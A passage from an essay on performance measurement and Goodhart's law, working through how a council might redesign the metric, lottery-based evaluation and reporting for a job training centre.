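A more radical proposal is to change how the council runs the centre. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay on management, argues that Goodhart's law applies only to indirect measures. For example, a count of smallpox cases still measures smallpox when a government tries to reduce it. On this view, a manager of managers should agree on the output she wants and the resources she will provide, then leave the rest to the people doing the work. If she needs proxies to watch every step, the underlying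 problem is that she doesn't trust them.

A reader of the essay replied that a government sees only detected or reported cases, and can lower both by testing less. Delegation also doesn't separate the centre's contribution from the external factors.

The case for delegation is stronger when the council mainly wants to improve the work. Manheim cites research by Rasul and colleagues suggesting that civil servants do better with more autonomy, which he considers incompatible with extensive measurement. He also recommends using many measures to give feedback rather than to decide rewards, for example to find staff who could mentor others. Limiting measures to feedback can be hard. English schools introduced a phonics check to find children who might struggle to read, and it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

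The essay accepts that few organisations can rely on complete trust. As a second-best, it recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly and treating a bad result as a reason to investigate. Investigating first suits a noisy metric well, because visiting a good centre unnecessarily wastes a day, while closing it could lose the town 30 jobs a year.

### A new metric for the training centre

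The original centre needs to add 10 points to pay for itself, and the council now judges it by its placement rate after six months. A redesign could start with the councillors' disagreement about vacancies and careers. Suppose they agree to value time in work, at 20,000 for a full year. The new outcome is the share of weeks in the year after the course in which a trainee worked at least 16 paid hours. A one-week job then counts for 1/52 of a full year.

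The council takes the figures from payroll records, so they no longer depend on who answers the telephone. These records leave out self-employed people, which would bias a comparison between trainees and other applicants only if the course changed how many people work for themselves. A plumbing course could do that, so the council would need tax returns as well to evaluate one.

When there are more applicants than places, the employment office draws lots among those eligible so that it can estimate what would have happened to them without a place. The council then uses different information for each decision.

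| Decision | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to renew the contract | Weeks worked by winners of the lottery, minus weeks worked by losers | Every three years |
| The manager's bonus | Trainees' weeks of work, compared with similar centres in the same year | Every year |
| How to improve the course | Results for short-term and long-term unemployed trainees, and an inspector's notes | Every term, with no money attached |

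Before adopting the plan, the council asks the centre's staff how they would cheat. They could accept only applicants who would find work easily. That used to raise the score, but under the lottery the applicants who lost would find work easily too, so the measured contribution would not rise and would probably fall. The trick could still raise the manager's bonus, which depends only on her trainees' results. The council therefore lets the employment office decide who is eligible as well as draw the lots, and compares trainees only with people at other centres who had been out of work for about as long. It also checks 20 randomly chosen jobs a year.

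Suppose a lottery gives 200 people places on the course each year and turns 200 away. Winners work 60% of the weeks and losers work 45%, so the course's estimated contribution is 15 percentage points. After one year, the 95% margin of error is at most 10 points either way, and perfect information would be worth up to about 16,000 a year. After three years, the margin is at most 6 points, and perfect information would be worth about 1,800 a year. Continuing the lottery just to make the estimate more precise is then worth very little, unless the course or the town changes.

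The lottery does not show whether trainees took jobs from residents who never applied. Suppose the council thinks it equally likely that none or half of the extra work came at those residents' expense. The town's gain is then either 15 or 7.5 points, an average of 11.25. This is above the break-even point of 10, so the council should renew the contract. But if the true gain is 7.5, renewing loses 2.5 points, or 100,000 a year. Since the council thinks there is a one in two chance of that loss, finding out which figure is right would be worth up to 50,000 a year, far more than narrowing the lottery's margin of error.

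The council could ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired, or join other councils in an experiment that opens extra training places in some towns but not others. Until it has the answer, it might publish its result like this: "Over three years, our trainees worked 15 more weeks in every 100 than applicants who lost the draw, give or take 6. We do not yet know how much of that work other residents would have done."
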